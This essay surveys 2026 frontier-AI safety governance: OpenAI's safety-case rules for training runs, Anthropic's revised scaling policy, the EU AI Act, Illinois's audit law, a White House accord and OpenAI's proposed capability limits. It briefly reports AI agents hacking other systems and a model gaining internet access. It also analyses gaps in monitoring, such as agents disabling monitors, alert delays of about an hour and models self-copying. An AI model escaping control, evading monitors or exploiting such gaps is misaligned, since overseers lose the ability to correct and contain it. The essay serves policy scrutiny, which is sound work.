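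A critic could object that an agent clever enough to break out might also be able to switch off the monitor. If every agent that broke out could do so, the risk would be up to 300 in a million, or 50 times as high. The company could respond by running the monitor on separate computers and testing whether agents can reach it.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. A safety case therefore aims at bounded-risk control, and somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Yampolskiy would not accept even a perfect safety case if it left some risk of extinction.

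### OpenAI's rule for training runs

On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any such run with a frontier model (one of the most advanced). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge as models improve, making it hard to be as rigorous as engineers are about aircraft or nuclear power.

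The documentation has to cover how the company trains the model to behave, how it confines it and how it monitors it. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, describes how OpenAI wants to check it:

1. A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
2. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
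3. If somebody later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a prepared plan to pause every run it affects.

The veto is a sensible answer to the unilateralist's curse, because it lets the most cautious reviewer decide. However, all the reviewers work for OpenAI, which loses time and money whenever they stop a run. The guidelines would also give auditors enough access to check the case, but the company was still finalising contracts with outside assessors on 9 October, according to The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

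OpenAI also puts the burden on its staff while a run is under way. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) introduced a rule for the most serious alerts from its monitors. If the teams on call can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, without having to show that anything is wrong. But the company allows itself up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after its monitors notice something, so an agent could have about an hour before anyone intervened. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a rival that doesn't do it has lower costs.

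The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, extends the safety review requirement to every move from research to employee use and then to public release. The company reports that it has introduced safety cases, and that it held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got limited internet access in September. It has since built a system that, according to OpenAI, can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, although somebody must first notice the problem and give that order.

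Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the September guidelines would be enough, but thought fully implementing them would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued that its culture was the problem. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he wants AI companies to be run like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection against human error, and doesn't think new rules alone will achieve this.

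The dissenting report is useful only if employees feel free to dissent. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in early October warned that their dismissal could discourage others from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

### What became of Anthropic's pledge to pause

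Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, had a simpler rule than its current one. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This placed the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to stop if it couldn't show that it was ready. Other companies made similar promises, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that early policies shared.

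Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company reasoned that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace of development.

That could well be true, but the same reasoning could keep everyone from stopping. If two equally advanced companies both have this policy, neither has to pause, even if each thinks the next model is too dangerous and would stop if the other did. The pledge now applies mainly when one company is well ahead, which is also when it has the least to lose by pausing.

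Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies instead on published plans for safety work and on Risk Reports, some of which outsiders review. In April, Anthropic strengthened outside review by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, request reviews and approve the reviewers. If a reviewer concludes that a report is wrong about a danger, Anthropic still isn't obliged to stop.

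Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also observed that the new policy is designed above all to be flexible. Anthropic can still slow down when it wants to, but it can also decide when to resume. By the end of November it had decided to delay the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and said this had nothing to do with any safety incident.

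### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act explicitly places part of the burden on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. A company may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply convincing reasons. The regulator doesn't first need to show that the model is dangerous.

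Article 55 then requires the company to test the model, including by simulated attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. It lists loss of control among four risks that companies must always consider. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, and to give the Commission a report on the model by the time they release it. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

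On paper, the code comes closer than any other legally backed arrangement to requiring evidence of control before development. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so one that accepted a 1 per cent chance of extinction could follow the code's procedure in full and still build a system that Bengio would want to stop.

The Act also doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. A company that trained a superintelligence purely for its own research might therefore have no obligations to the Commission until it decided to release the model, although people could lose control of it much earlier. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its European and Californian obligations, covers models it has released but only "in some cases" those it uses internally. The concern with internal use is that a model might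 get around oversight.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, but withdrawal would come too late if people could no longer control the model.

### Illinois and the independent auditor

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, large developers have to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally. They also have to publish a report before they release a new model, but they don't need the state's approval for any of these steps.

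Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois's SB 315 the first American law to require large AI developers to be audited. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the annual audits start a year later, so as of 2026 no developer has had to pass one.

Cooley (2026) sees the audit as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their procedures work. This is progress, because a company can no longer meet its whole burden by describing its procedures. But the auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework. Suppose a framework requires staff to test whether a model can copy itself to outside computers but doesn't specify what to do if it can. The company could run the test, find that the model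 can copy itself, release it anyway, and still pass that part of the audit.

The attorney general and the state's emergency agency may not be able to judge the audit either, because they receive a redacted version. The company first removes whatever it believes it must to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security (DLA Piper, 2026).

Other duties begin only after something has gone wrong. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Carahsoft gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.006 per cent of revenue, whereas the maximum European fine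 would be $1.5 billion.

A federal rule could eventually replace parts of the Illinois law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a procedure that lets the state accept compliance with federal requirements at least equivalent to its own.

### The White House accord

The federal government has preferred to ask AI companies for cooperation rather than require it. In June, President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that requests about a month's access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An earlier draft had requested 90 days. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

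On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because Trump ordered officials the same day to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents. The accord therefore concerns today's most advanced models and sets no special conditions for building an AI that far surpasses people.

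*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor assesses them, and an independent committee of the board makes sure any problems get fixed. The controls are also supposed to keep models from hacking into other systems, as several of the signatories' models had recently done.

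The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it applies earlier than many rules do. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. A company could report that it had kept its word whether its auditor spent months trying to make a model escape or a week reading documents. Trump called the accord morally binding and thought AI companies should police themselves. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a passage allowing that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

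### OpenAI's proposed limits

The proposal closest to the demand for proof before development came from a developer, OpenAI. On 30 November, its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and they asked other developers to make the same commitment.

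They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. They don't regard proof that an AI is aligned as proof that it can be controlled. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

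For the first threshold, OpenAI wants developers to show that they can reliably monitor what a model is doing. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score that is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare across companies and miss gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing a threshold based only on perplexity, which is a good reason to use other tests as well. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published for its own models.

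The standard requires sufficient safeguards, which is still bounded-risk control, so Yampolskiy would reject it. But it does put the burden of proof on the company before the more capable system exists, as he wants. If every leading developer had to meet the same standard, none would fall behind the others by waiting, as Anthropic risked doing under its pledge. OpenAI leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments would play. Until this is settled, a company that can't show its safeguards are sufficient is held back only by its own promise. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 and gave it up in 2026.
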